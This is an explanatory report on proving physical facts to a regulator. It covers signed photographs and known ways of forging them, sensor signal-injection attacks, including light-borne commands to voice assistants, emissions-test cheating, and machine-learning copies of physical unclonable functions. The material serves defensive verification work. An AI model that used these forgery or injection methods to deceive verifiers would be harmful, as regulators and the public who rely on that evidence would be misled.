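3. It writes the assertions, such as the time, the camera model and perhaps the location, and hashes those too.
4. It signs a short record containing all these hashes with a private key, and attaches a certificate for the matching public key.

The certificate ties the key to a product, such as a camera model or a phone's camera app, and sometimes to a single device, but it contains no information about the scene.

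A viewer's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and follows the certificate up to an authority on its trusted list. It should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate. If an outside time service has stamped the manifest, the viewer knows that the picture existed by the stamped time.

The camera signs a picture after its software has assembled it, so a false picture introduced before step 4 receives a valid signature. Anyone can also delete the manifest afterwards. When Android Authority removed it from an AI-edited picture, neither a Pixel 10 Pro phone nor the Content Credentials website could detect the use of AI. This is a serious problem for newspaper readers, who routinely see unsigned pictures, but the factory's regulator can refuse any picture that is unsigned.

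### Proving that an edit was harmless

Newspapers routinely crop and resize photographs. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that these edits don't alter the facts of a scene but do change the file's digital fingerprint, so the camera's signature no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA can sign the new version, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that viewers must then trust the software.

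A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for that trust. PhotoProof, which Naveh and Tromer proposed in 2016, proves that a published picture came from a signed original through permitted edits only. For a crop, the public statement is the published picture P and the key that viewers accept. The witness is the original picture O, its signature and the position (a, b) of the crop's corner. The proof shows that:

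- the signature is valid for O;
- P(i, j) = O(a + i, b + j) for every pixel (i, j) in P.

When an editor halves a picture's width and height, the second condition instead requires each pixel of P to be the rounded average of a two-by-two block in O. The proof reveals nothing about the parts of O that the editor cut away, which might include a bystander's face. PhotoProof also supports rotation, flipping and brightness changes, and a later editor can extend the proof without the original.

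The costs have fallen, but mostly for small pictures. *ZK-IMG* (2022) reports the following for reducing a high-definition picture to standard definition:

| | Crop | Resize |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proof | 7.8 s | 7.5 s |
| Checking the proof | 6.1 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Size of the proof | 7 KB | 7 KB |
| Peak memory | 1.72 GB | 1.72 GB |

Some other edits needed up to 15.7 GB. A high-definition frame has only one or two million pixels, while a professional camera often records more than 20 million. VerITAS, a later system by Datta and colleagues, handles large pictures and works with C2PA signatures. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes its security as robust but says it needs significant computing power and bandwidth. The paper proposes a signature that needs fewer resources but allows no edits except cropping.

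Somebody still has to decide which edits are harmless. The factory could photograph its meter and a pipe that carries gas around the meter, then crop out the pipe. The proof would still verify, and because it hides the rest of the original, the regulator could not see what had been cropped. For this use, a regulator should probably require the uncropped photo.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide metadata. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* demonstrates a proof that the location a camera recorded is within a given distance of a public landmark. The proof does not reveal the coordinates.

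### Canon's and Nikon's extracted keys

Canon and Nikon sold cameras with verification features long before C2PA existed. In 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras, and in 2011 it announced the same for Nikon cameras. It published absurd doctored pictures that the makers' software accepted as originals.

Both systems assumed that a camera's owner could not read the key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key and told no one could have gone on signing false pictures without the camera, as with a stolen attestation key.

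Newer designs keep the key in a secure chip. Starling Lab, which worked with professional cameras that sign C2PA manifests, says this prevents anyone from extracting or cloning the key. Even if that is right, the chip may sign a picture that the camera's sensor never captured.

### The Nikon Z6 III and Google's Pixel phones

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, Adam Horshack, a photographer with access to two of these cameras, found a way to obtain a false signature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* traces the problem to a feature that combines several exposures into one picture. The feature let the camera with signing enabled use a picture from the one without it and sign the result as its own. The signed picture passed the online check run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry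 group that promotes the C2PA standard.

The designers had assumed that every picture reaching the signing step came from the camera's own sensor, but an old creative feature that combines exposures violated that assumption. Horshack exploited it with a second camera body, without breaking any cryptography. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reports that he later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon considered the signing function a beta version, but it was open to the public. The simplest repair would be to stop signing combined exposures, and photographers would lose very little.

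Google's Pixel phones had a more general weakness. Lynch and Hanna (2025) say in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10 phones were the first to add Content Credentials to every photo from the Pixel Camera app. The app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. Google (2025) lists the Titan M2 security chip among the technologies behind the feature.

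In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed that someone who takes control of an Android phone's operating system can make the phone's chip sign any file without extracting its keys. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, explains that the phone's attestation doesn't reliably reveal a takeover that exploits a flaw. He produced an AI-generated picture that verified as an unedited Pixel photograph and a video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera.

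Buchanan first used a low-cost attack on the phone's hardware. By the time he published, others had released software that could take over fully updated Pixel phones, so a forger needed no special equipment and little skill. He had reported the problem to the companies involved at least 90 days before publishing.

He concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way nobody can realistically patch. This may be too pessimistic about stopping ordinary forgers, since Google can fix software flaws and refuse keys to unpatched phones. On one Samsung phone, an update also stopped his original hardware method. But a factory facing a large fine would need only one vulnerable phone to forge pictures. Hardware already sold is hard to fix, and governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile undisclosed flaws.

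### Photographs of screens

Recapture doesn't require a technical flaw. The factory displays a false picture of its meter on a good monitor and photographs it with an untampered camera. The signature and the recorded time are both genuine. A forger's main expense is a screen or print whose dots, reflections and edges don't show in the photograph.

Sony's system records whether the subject had depth. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* claims that the technology can distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a flat picture on a screen. Photographers pay $24.99 a year for the signing licence and can then obtain a report to share with clients. The service covers still photographs but not video.

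A depth check should work well on the factory's meter, because its display, case and pipes are at different distances from the lens. It is less informative for a distant skyline, which looks almost as flat as a screen, or for a genuine photograph of a document. It cannot detect a staged scene, such as a second meter the factory built for the purpose. Sony says its reports do not verify whether a photo shows what someone claims it shows.

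Software can also look for traces of a screen in the picture, such as interference patterns between the screen's pixels and the camera's. When recapture is rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 signed pictures show screens, and that the detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It will flag about 9 or 10 recaptures and 200 genuine pictures, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. A detector's real error rate depends heavily on the screens and cameras involved, and forgers can try new ones until a picture passes.

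heise online's *Photo news* considers the threat exaggerated. It argues that a photograph of the US president on a monitor in some village would have little credibility, because the record also shows who took the picture, where and when. A picture from a well-known agency photographer outside the White House would have much more. This is a good argument for news photography, where a photographer who fakes a picture could lose a career. It does much less for the regulator, because the factory can put its monitor next to its own meter and take the picture on the right day.

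Canon launched an image verification system for newsrooms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, initially for two professional cameras. Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms* says that the system issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and lets an organisation check a picture's history from arrival to publication. Reuters tested the system before the launch, and Canon says it recorded the data reliably. That result concerns normal use and gives little evidence about whether a determined owner could deceive the camera.

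### Apple's signing sensor

In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In its design document, Apple (2026) objects that earlier systems sign a picture only after software has processed it, so someone could insert false data between the sensor and the software, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. Apple therefore put a signing key in the sensor.

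1. Each sensor generates its own key at the factory. Apple certifies the public half and records which sensor belongs to which phone.
2. In Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state in which its firmware cannot alter the pixels. It signs the raw data immediately after capture.
3. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. The result is a "digital negative".
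4. If the photographer wants a finished picture, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected servers. They check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and chip come from the same phone.
5. The servers do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and Apple signs the result.

This should stop an attack like Buchanan's, because an attacker who controls the phone's operating system no longer controls the signed pixels. A forger also cannot move a genuine sensor into another device without failing the pairing check. Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), a Spanish translation of the document, adds that Apple lists every version of the server software in a public log and lets outsiders inspect it. The phone sends data only to a server that attests to running a listed version. Most of these assurances come from Apple,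 and they will be more convincing once outsiders have spent time attacking the phones.

The timestamps are especially useful for compliance. Phones collect a signed time from Apple about every 15 minutes on average, and request another after taking a picture. If the phone received one at 14:00 and the next at 14:12, the picture was taken in those 12 minutes. An ordinary timestamp would show only that the picture existed by 14:12, so the factory could submit a picture taken in January.

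Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* notes that the window can be much wider if the phone is offline. If the earlier time fails its check, Apple uses 31 March 2026, a date before the feature existed. If the later time is missing, Apple uses the time its servers developed the picture. A regulator should therefore set a maximum width for the window as well as checking the signature.

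None of this stops the factory from photographing a screen. If it displays January's picture and photographs it in June, Apple's timestamps will correctly give a time in June. Apple's servers use a neural network to judge whether the raw data looks like the output of an Apple sensor, but photographing a screen produces real sensor data. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple's document does not specify whether this analysis also looks for recapture. Sam Gregory, who works with the human-rights organisation WITNESS and was briefed by Apple before the launch, otherwise considers the feature the most reliable capture method yet.

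InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection about screens and also pointed out that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Every finished picture carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell which phone took it or whether two pictures share a source. This protects a photographer in a war zone, but it also removes the context that heise relies on, unless the photographer comes forward. The regulator would instead want one known phone assigned to each factory.

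### Revoking signatures after pictures have spread

Nikon suspended its signing service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong, because the flaw had existed since the service began and a false picture's signature looked like any other. If a key leaks on a known date, trusted timestamps can show which pictures were signed earlier and can still be trusted, but Nikon had no date before which all its signatures were reliable.

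PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that existing users could still sign pictures after the suspension, as long as they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud. The available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's false pictures still passed. When he made the tools check for them, the pictures failed. Nikon switched off its own verification site for all its cameras, according to heise, while other sites continued to accept the pictures.

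heise thinks that few fakes resulted, since hardly anyone was using the system yet. In wider use, the same picture could be valid on one website and invalid on another, and a reader who had seen a "verified" label last week would probably never hear that it had been withdrawn. A regulator can avoid this by naming one checking program, requiring it to consult current revocation lists and rechecking stored pictures whenever a list changes.

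Finding the right certificates to revoke is harder with hacked phones, because their keys come from the same chips and servers as everyone else's. Buchanan says that YouTube's label disappeared from his video on the day he published, presumably because someone at Google removed it, which works when a forger has announced the forgery.

Apple planned for revocation from the start. It can revoke a single picture or every picture from a particular sensor, according to the design document quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Viewers' devices check pictures against a locally stored list, so nobody learns which picture a viewer is looking at. To support revocation, Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took each picture, but the service holding that record cannot see the pictures.

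This gives Apple a great deal of power over evidence. A commenter on *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) worried that someone could compromise a journalist's phone to get all its pictures revoked. Revoking pictures individually reduces this danger, provided Apple can tell which ones are false. An outside body to hear appeals would also help, particularly if a government wanted the pictures revoked.

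### What a signed photograph can prove

Apple advertises Reference Image as a way to "prove the authenticity of a photo". Proof that the factory's weekly photograph is authentic would give the regulator only some of the information it needs.

| The regulator's question | What a valid signature contributes | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since the camera signed it? | Strong evidence that nobody has | A checking program that the regulator controls |
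| When did the factory take the picture? | A latest time, if an outside service stamped it, and an earliest time with Apple's system | A limit on the gap between the two times |
| Did a camera's sensor record these pixels? | Good evidence, unless someone has compromised the device or its firmware has a flaw | Current revocation lists |
| Was a meter really in front of the lens? | Very little | Depth data and pictures from several angles |
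| Was it the right meter, with nothing hidden outside the frame? | Nothing | Serial numbers, plans of the site and a visit |

A signature can still help with the middle rows if the person holding the camera has no reason to cheat. An inspector who photographs the meter on an unannounced visit can say where she stood and what lay outside the frame. The signature protects her picture against later editing, including by her own office, and makes it harder for the factory to claim that she invented it. Nuclear inspectors go further and leave their own cameras on site in sealed housings. A factory that photographs its own meter can choose the scene, the screen and the phone, so the regulator should treat even a validly signed picture as the factory's statement.

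## Deceiving a sensor before its data is signed

A meter, like a signing camera, can put a valid signature on a false reading, and a cheat can interfere at several points before the meter signs.

### From the gas to the signature

Suppose the meter in the factory's chimney uses infrared light, which carbon dioxide absorbs. It produces a signed reading in six steps:

1. A lamp shines through the gas. The more carbon dioxide there is, the less light reaches the other side.
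2. A transducer, the part that converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal, turns the remaining light into a tiny voltage.
3. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, and a filter removes unwanted frequencies.
4. An analog-to-digital converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and records each sample as a number.
5. A processor calculates the day's emissions from these numbers and the speed of the gas.
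6. A security chip signs the result.

The signature shows that nobody has changed the result since step 6. It doesn't protect steps 1 to 5, where each component accepts the previous one's output without checking it. *SoK* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on sensors, calls this a "chain of blind trust". The gas carries no signature for the transducer to check, and *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen) argues that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical signal fundamentally cannot be authenticated.

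For a sensor connected by cable to the rest of the meter, *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) proposes sending alternating currents into the sensor and identifying it by its response. This should detect a substituted sensor, but it would not detect that the original sensor was measuring diluted gas.

A cheat can change the sensor's surroundings, behave well only while the regulator is measuring, or inject a false signal into the electronics.

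### Cotton in Xi'an's air monitors

In March 2016 an environmental official in the Chinese city of Xi'an had his staff stuff cotton gauze into air-sampling equipment several times, according to Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). The gauze filtered out smog particles, which lowered the pollution readings without anyone touching the electronics. The official told the court that he was under "immense pressure", because his performance reviews depended on the readings.

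The monitors may well have correctly measured the air that reached them. In a similar example from Yan and colleagues, a thermometer heated with a hairdryer gives a true reading of the air next to it. Their survey leaves out such tricks because a better sensor cannot prevent them. Photographing a screen deceives a camera in the same way.

Asia Times reports that the staff also removed surveillance tapes to hide what they had done. NDTV, citing a local newspaper, says that abnormal readings alerted the national environmental authority, and a police investigation followed. Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that officials in a second district had used cotton balls, and that seven people went to prison for 15 to 22 months. The people running the stations worked for offices whose reputations depended on the readings, so a signature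 from their equipment would have been weak evidence even if no one had used cotton.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen changed how its diesel cars behaved during tests, without tampering with the regulators' instruments. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. Steering was a useful sign because in a laboratory the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

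Every laboratory reading was accurate, so signing the readings would have made no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the deception.

The factory could do the same by burning cleaner fuel on inspection days. A meter that runs all year removes most of this opportunity, provided the factory cannot tell when the readings count.

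### How signal injection works

Signal injection exploits the electronics in steps 2 to 4. Engineers describe each component of a sensor with an equation for its output:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the signal coming into component i, nᵢ is noise, and fᵢ describes what the component does to them. Yan and colleagues represent an attack by adding a deliberate noise term aᵢ to nᵢ. The attacker chooses these terms to move the final number towards the value they want. To succeed, they have to get a signal into the circuit and make it look like a plausible reading by the time the converter has digitised it.

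The attacker's signal enters the sensor through unintended coupling. Any wire can act as an antenna, so radio waves produce small voltages in it. A digital circuit running at 2 volts might ignore anything below 1 volt, but a microphone's signal is only about a thousandth of a volt before amplification, so a weak transmitter can overpower it.

Nonlinearity can then move the signal to a frequency that the sensor accepts. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input v by a constant, but a real one produces something closer to A·v + B·v². If the input contains two tones, the squared term creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 40 and 41 kilohertz are too high for people to hear, but their difference is 1 kilohertz, within the range of speech. A filter after the amplifier removes the two original tones and leaves the false one.

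Aliasing has a similar effect in the converter. If the converter takes 100 samples a second of a signal that vibrates exactly 100 times a second, each sample measures the vibration at the same point in its cycle, so the converter records a constant value. The same effect can make a wagon wheel seem to stand still in a film. Designers put a filter before the converter to remove fast signals, but real filters weaken frequencies close to the cut-off without fully removing them.

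### Microphones, accelerometers and cameras

In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used radio waves to insert false sound into a webcam and a Bluetooth headset from 1 to 2 metres away, with a transmitter of less than 100 milliwatts. The sound was clear enough to enter a credit-card number into a bank's automated telephone service. With a 10-watt amplifier, they could also stop three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker from pacing at distances between 0.68 and 1.57 metres in open air. Salt water, which imitates the body, cut the range to about 5 centimetres or less, and the researchers saw no urgent risk to public health.

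Sound can deceive a motion sensor. An accelerometer, the chip that detects movement in phones and fitness trackers, contains a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes it vibrate. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 models with a loudspeaker 10 centimetres away, and 17 gave false readings. An attacker could steer the output of 15 models for seconds at a time, and of 13 models for as long as the sound played; 11 models allowed both. With a $5 speaker, the researchers made a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour.

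*Light Commands* (2020) achieved a much longer range by shining light at microphones and varying its brightness to match the sound wave of a voice. The microphones registered the light as sound. Voice assistants including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant accepted commands from more than 100 metres away, through clear glass windows.

*Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) reports altering pictures with radio waves. A CCD sensor turns light into electric charge and moves the charge across the chip before digitising it. The radio waves add false charge along the way, so a sensor that signed its own pixels would sign the altered picture. According to the paper, CCDs are particularly vulnerable because the charge travels so far. Phone cameras generally use a different type of sensor.

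The model of Yan and colleagues puts these experiments in order by where the false signal enters:

| Sensor | What the attacker sends | Where it enters | How it becomes a plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | Sound | At the transducer | Aliasing, or an overloaded amplifier |
| Microphone in a voice assistant | Light | At the transducer | The light varies as a voice would |
| Microphone in a headset or webcam | Radio waves | On the wire after the transducer | Nonlinearity or aliasing |
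| Heart device | Radio waves | On the leads to the heart | They match the frequencies of a heartbeat |
| CCD camera | Radio waves | After light has become charge | They add to the real charge |

An attack needs every step in its chain, so a designer can stop it by blocking any one of them. But attackers can also combine steps from different attacks. Yan and colleagues point out that the radio attack on microphones and an earlier sound attack on drones together contained the ingredients of the accelerometer attack. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey, still finds the understanding of these weaknesses fragmented, and notes that the unlimited variety of possible attack signals makes defence harder. A certificate that a meter resists known attacks is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that the meter will resist new ones.

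### Shielding and random tests

Cheap shielding works well against radio waves. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with conducting material, and the injected signal fell by more than 40 decibels despite large holes for the lens, the microphone and other parts. An attacker would need more than 10,000 times the power to compensate. A filter had a similar effect. A bipolar heart lead, which lets the device subtract interference common to two wires, cut the signal by 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000.

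An attacker can make up for lost signal by moving closer. Received power falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a transmitter that worked at 2 metres would have to come within about 2 centimetres to overcome 40 decibels of shielding. This is a serious obstacle for someone outside the fence but not for the factory. Shielding also can't block the quantity the sensor has to measure, such as gas for a gas meter or sound for a microphone.

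Random probing checks for the false signal itself. It suits active sensors, which emit energy and measure what comes back, like the infrared meter with its lamp. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a scheme in which the sensor stops transmitting at random moments. Anything it still receives must come from somewhere else. An attacker who notices the pause will try to stop too, but physical equipment takes time to react.

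*Sampling Race* challenges that timing assumption. The sensor checks for a leftover signal only when it takes a sample, so a fast enough attacker can stop transmitting before the next sample. PyCRA's extended version makes the pauses harder to spot by adding periods in which the sensor's own signal is weak compared with the background noise. Faster sampling would also leave the attacker less time to stop.

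A passive sensor, such as a thermometer, sends out nothing, but the meter that reads it can cut the sensor's power at random moments and check whether a signal remains on the wire. Suppose the factory injects a false signal for two hours a day, and the meter switches its sensor off briefly at 50 random moments. Each test has a 1 in 12 chance of falling within the two hours, so the chance of catching the false signal at least once is 1 − (11/12)^50, or about 99%. This assumes that the meter always recognises a remaining signal and that the factory cannot tell when the sensor is off.

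These tests do not detect diluted gas. When the infrared lamp goes out, the light disappears as it should, and when the lamp comes back on, the meter accurately measures the diluted gas, which contains too little carbon dioxide.

### Several meters that have to agree

A verifier can make cheating harder by measuring related quantities with different kinds of instrument. Shoukry and colleagues give the example of a car's satellite positioning receiver and its odometer. If the two imply different speeds, one of them is faulty or under attack. False satellite signals would deceive the receiver but would not affect the odometer, which measures the turning of the wheels.

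Suppose a computing site has agreed to use no more than 10 megawatts but actually uses 12. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, which cooling water carries away:

heat in kilowatts = litres of water per second × 4.19 × rise in temperature in °C

If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 12 megawatts of heat takes about 286 litres of water a second. Suppose also that the site's network normally carries 10 terabytes an hour for each megawatt of computing.

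| Instrument | True reading | Reading that fits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | 12 MW | 10 MW |
| Cooling-flow meter | 286 litres a second | 239 litres a second |
| Network counter | 120 terabytes an hour | 100 terabytes an hour |

If the operator lowers only the power meter's reading, the cooling-water reading still shows 12 megawatts of heat. The operator has to falsify all three readings and keep them consistent as the load changes through the day. A radio signal that distorts the power meter's reading may not affect the other two instruments.

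The verifier can rely on the link between power and heat more than on the network figure, because that link is physical, while some computing jobs need much less communication than others. The heat calculation also needs thermometers, and the operator could falsify those instead of the flow meter if they are easier to reach. Small amounts of cheating will pass in any case. If the verifier allows a 5% mismatch for measurement error, the site can use 10.5 megawatts and lower only the power meter's reading.

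If each false reading had an independent 30% chance of escaping notice, all three would escape only 2.7% of the time. But the chances are rarely independent when one operator controls the building. If all three instruments send their readings to the same computer for signing, an attacker can falsify all of them by altering that computer. Each instrument should therefore sign its own data. That may still not be enough, because Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015) showed in *Sensor-based Proximity Detection in the Face of Active Adversaries* that an attacker can control several kinds of environmental sensor at once. A second hall with its own power supply, cooling and network would also go unmeasured, like the factory's second chimney.

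### When the owner is the adversary

Most research on sensor security assumes an attacker who cannot touch the sensor. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker can study a similar sensor but not tamper with the target. Trippel and colleagues exclude even brief physical access. PyCRA also assumes, reasonably, that the measured object is trustworthy, because nobody can easily replace an aircraft's engine or a patient's heart. These assumptions suit a car maker worried about strangers, but they don't hold when the attacker is the factory, which owns the chimney and can spend months experimenting beside the meter.

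An owner with that much access probably wouldn't use signal injection. The experiments above are research demonstrations, and the real frauds in Xi'an and at Volkswagen didn't need a transmitter. A regulator should therefore make it hard to dilute the gas or reach the probe before defending against radio waves.

A tamper-proof case would help protect the meter's electronics, but the factory might also influence what is inside the case. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines malicious analog circuitry added to a sensor in the supply chain. The sensor behaves normally until it receives a trigger signal, and can then stop working or report false values. Ordinary calibration would probably miss such a circuit, because an honest laboratory would not send the trigger. The regulator can reduce this risk by buying the meters itself and assigning them to factories at random, but this doesn't help if the manufacturer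 has altered every meter.

The regulator also needs some measurements that the owner cannot prepare for. In Xi'an, the readings looked wrong to an authority outside the city, and Volkswagen's cars failed on roads where the software did not detect test conditions. At the factory, an inspector could arrive unannounced with a portable meter, sample gas from a different point in the chimney, and compare the result with the signed reading for the same hour. If the installed meter shows 27 tonnes a day and the portable one shows a rate of 30 tonnes a day, the regulator knows something is wrong, even without knowing how the factory altered the reading. The inspector must reach the chimney quickly, because a factory that can keep her at the gate for an hour has time to shut off the diluting air.

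## Tying an identity to a physical object

An inspector who compares her portable meter with the factory's installed one must know that the installed meter is the one the regulator calibrated in January and that nobody has opened it since. A serial number gives little assurance, because the factory can engrave the same number on another meter. Arms inspectors have the same problem with warheads, though a cheat there may be able to spend far more on a copy. Most solutions begin with a random physical detail of the object that nobody, including its maker, knows how to reproduce.

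### From a glass token to silicon

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is an object whose response to a physical stimulus is repeatable and depends on tiny irregularities left by manufacture. *Physical one-way functions* (Pappu, Recht and colleagues, 2002) describes an early one, a block of clear epoxy about a centimetre square and full of tiny glass spheres. Laser light scatters off the spheres into a speckled pattern, which a camera records. The pattern changes with the angle of the laser, so each angle serves as a different challenge. MIT News reports that the positions of the spheres contain about a trillion bits.

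A verifier can use such an object as follows:

1. At enrolment, before giving the object away, it tries many random challenges and stores the responses in a secret list.
2. To check the object later, it picks a challenge from the list and measures the response again.
3. It accepts the object if the new response is close enough to the stored one.
4. It crosses the challenge off the list, because an eavesdropper may have recorded the response.

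The match cannot be exact because temperature and voltage affect the response. Suppose a chip gives one-bit responses and repeats 95% of them correctly. In a test of 128 challenges, the genuine chip will get about 6 wrong, while a different chip will get about 64 wrong. If the verifier allows up to 25 errors, it will almost never reject the right chip or accept a different one.

Silicon physical unclonable functions (PUFs) get their randomness from small differences between parts that should be identical. A strong PUF accepts a huge number of challenges and sends its responses outside the chip. A weak PUF has few responses, as few as one, and the chip uses them internally to make a secret key. Ordinary memory cells can serve as a weak PUF because many cells each tend to start at the same value, 0 or 1, every time the power comes on.

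A key with one wrong bit is useless, so a weak PUF needs error correction inside the chip. In a simple version, five cells start up as 10110 at enrolment, and the designer assigns them a key bit of 1, written as 11111. The chip stores the positions where the two differ, 01001, as helper data. If the cells later start up with one error, as 10100, the chip flips the positions marked in the helper data and gets 11101. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the right key bit. The helper data can be public, because it would be the same if the key bit were 0 and the cells had started up as 01001.

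### Why software can imitate an arbiter circuit

The classic strong PUF is the arbiter circuit. It sends two electrical signals through a series of stages, often 64, and at each stage one bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths. A component at the end outputs +1 or −1 depending on which signal arrives first. Each path is slightly faster or slower than designed, so two chips of the same design respond differently.

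With 2^64 possible challenges, nobody can record every response. But the delays simply add up along the way, which gives the additive delay model:

response = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + w₆₅)

The weights w are fixed and depend on the delays in that particular chip. Each xᵢ is +1 if the signals swap an even number of times from stage i to the end, and −1 if the number is odd, because every swap turns one signal's lead into the other's. Anyone who sees the challenge can calculate the x values.

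The chip's behaviour therefore depends on 65 unknown weights, and each recorded pair of challenge and response narrows their possible values. In a toy circuit with three weights, a response of +1 to x = (1, −1, 1) shows that w₁ + w₃ is greater than w₂. A few hundred such inequalities determine the 65 weights quite closely. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights by starting with guesses and adjusting them until they reproduce the recorded responses.

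Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, measured how many pairs this takes, using a PC worth less than €1,000:

| Correct predictions | Pairs for 64 stages | Training time | Pairs for 128 stages | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 640 | 0.01 s | 1,350 | 0.06 s |
| 99% | 2,555 | 0.13 s | 5,570 | 0.51 s |
| 99.9% | 18,050 | 0.60 s | 39,200 | 2.10 s |

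These pairs came from simulated circuits that followed the additive model exactly. Physical circuits are noisier, but *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports 90% accuracy from only 500 pairs taken from real chips.

A software model of the circuit needs only 95% accuracy to pass. After a temperature change of 45 °C, a real 64-stage circuit matches its own earlier responses only about that often, so a verifier that tolerates the circuit's errors must also tolerate the model's. These circuits run at a few megahertz, so a factory with the meter on its premises could collect thousands of challenge-response pairs in a fraction of a second. It could then replace the meter with software that answers the regulator, who would see nothing unusual.

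Designers responded by combining several arbiter circuits into one output, which is −1 if an odd number of them give −1. With four circuits of 64 stages, Rührmair and colleagues needed 12,000 pairs and less than four minutes to reach 99% accuracy. With six, they needed 200,000 pairs and 31 hours. Adding circuits also makes the chip less reliable. If each circuit independently repeats its output 95% of the time, a combination of six repeats its output only 77% of the time.

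Becker attacked a commercial radio tag based on a PUF and built a software copy that the test software accepted as genuine.

Newer designs have tended to last a few years before someone breaks them. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the interpose PUF, which researchers proposed in 2018 and broke in 2020. A 2020 design that feeds intermediate results into later stages was broken in 2024. Designs often pass standard tests of randomness shortly before someone learns to predict them. Fei and colleagues therefore propose estimating how well any attacker could predict a new response from a given set of pairs, without training a particular model. Buyers could rely on such an estimate more than on the failure of known attacks, but a regulator who needs a tag to last ten years should probably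 avoid strong PUFs made from delay circuits.

A weak PUF is safer because its raw responses never leave the chip. An attacker has no responses to learn from and must probe the chip's internal signals or find a leak. The key derived from the responses works like any other key in a chip, including the attestation keys discussed earlier, so the factory may still be able to use the chip as a signing oracle.

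### Tags made of reflective particles

An inspector who can visit the object can examine a random pattern directly, without electronics. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed the reflective particle tag for this purpose. *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* traces the tag to work in the 1990s for START, the US-Soviet arms reduction treaty. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, inspectors can issue 100 tags, and any missile they find without one is illegal. They don't have to gather the missiles in one place to count them, but tags don't help them find hidden ones.

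*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) describes a tag made of flakes of a crystalline mineral in a clear adhesive, applied directly to the object. Each flake reflects light only in certain directions, so a lamp produces a pattern of bright spots that changes when the lamp moves. Experienced inspectors could match photographs of the same tag very reliably, but they could not detect the small shifts in a careful counterfeit, so Sandia turned to computers.

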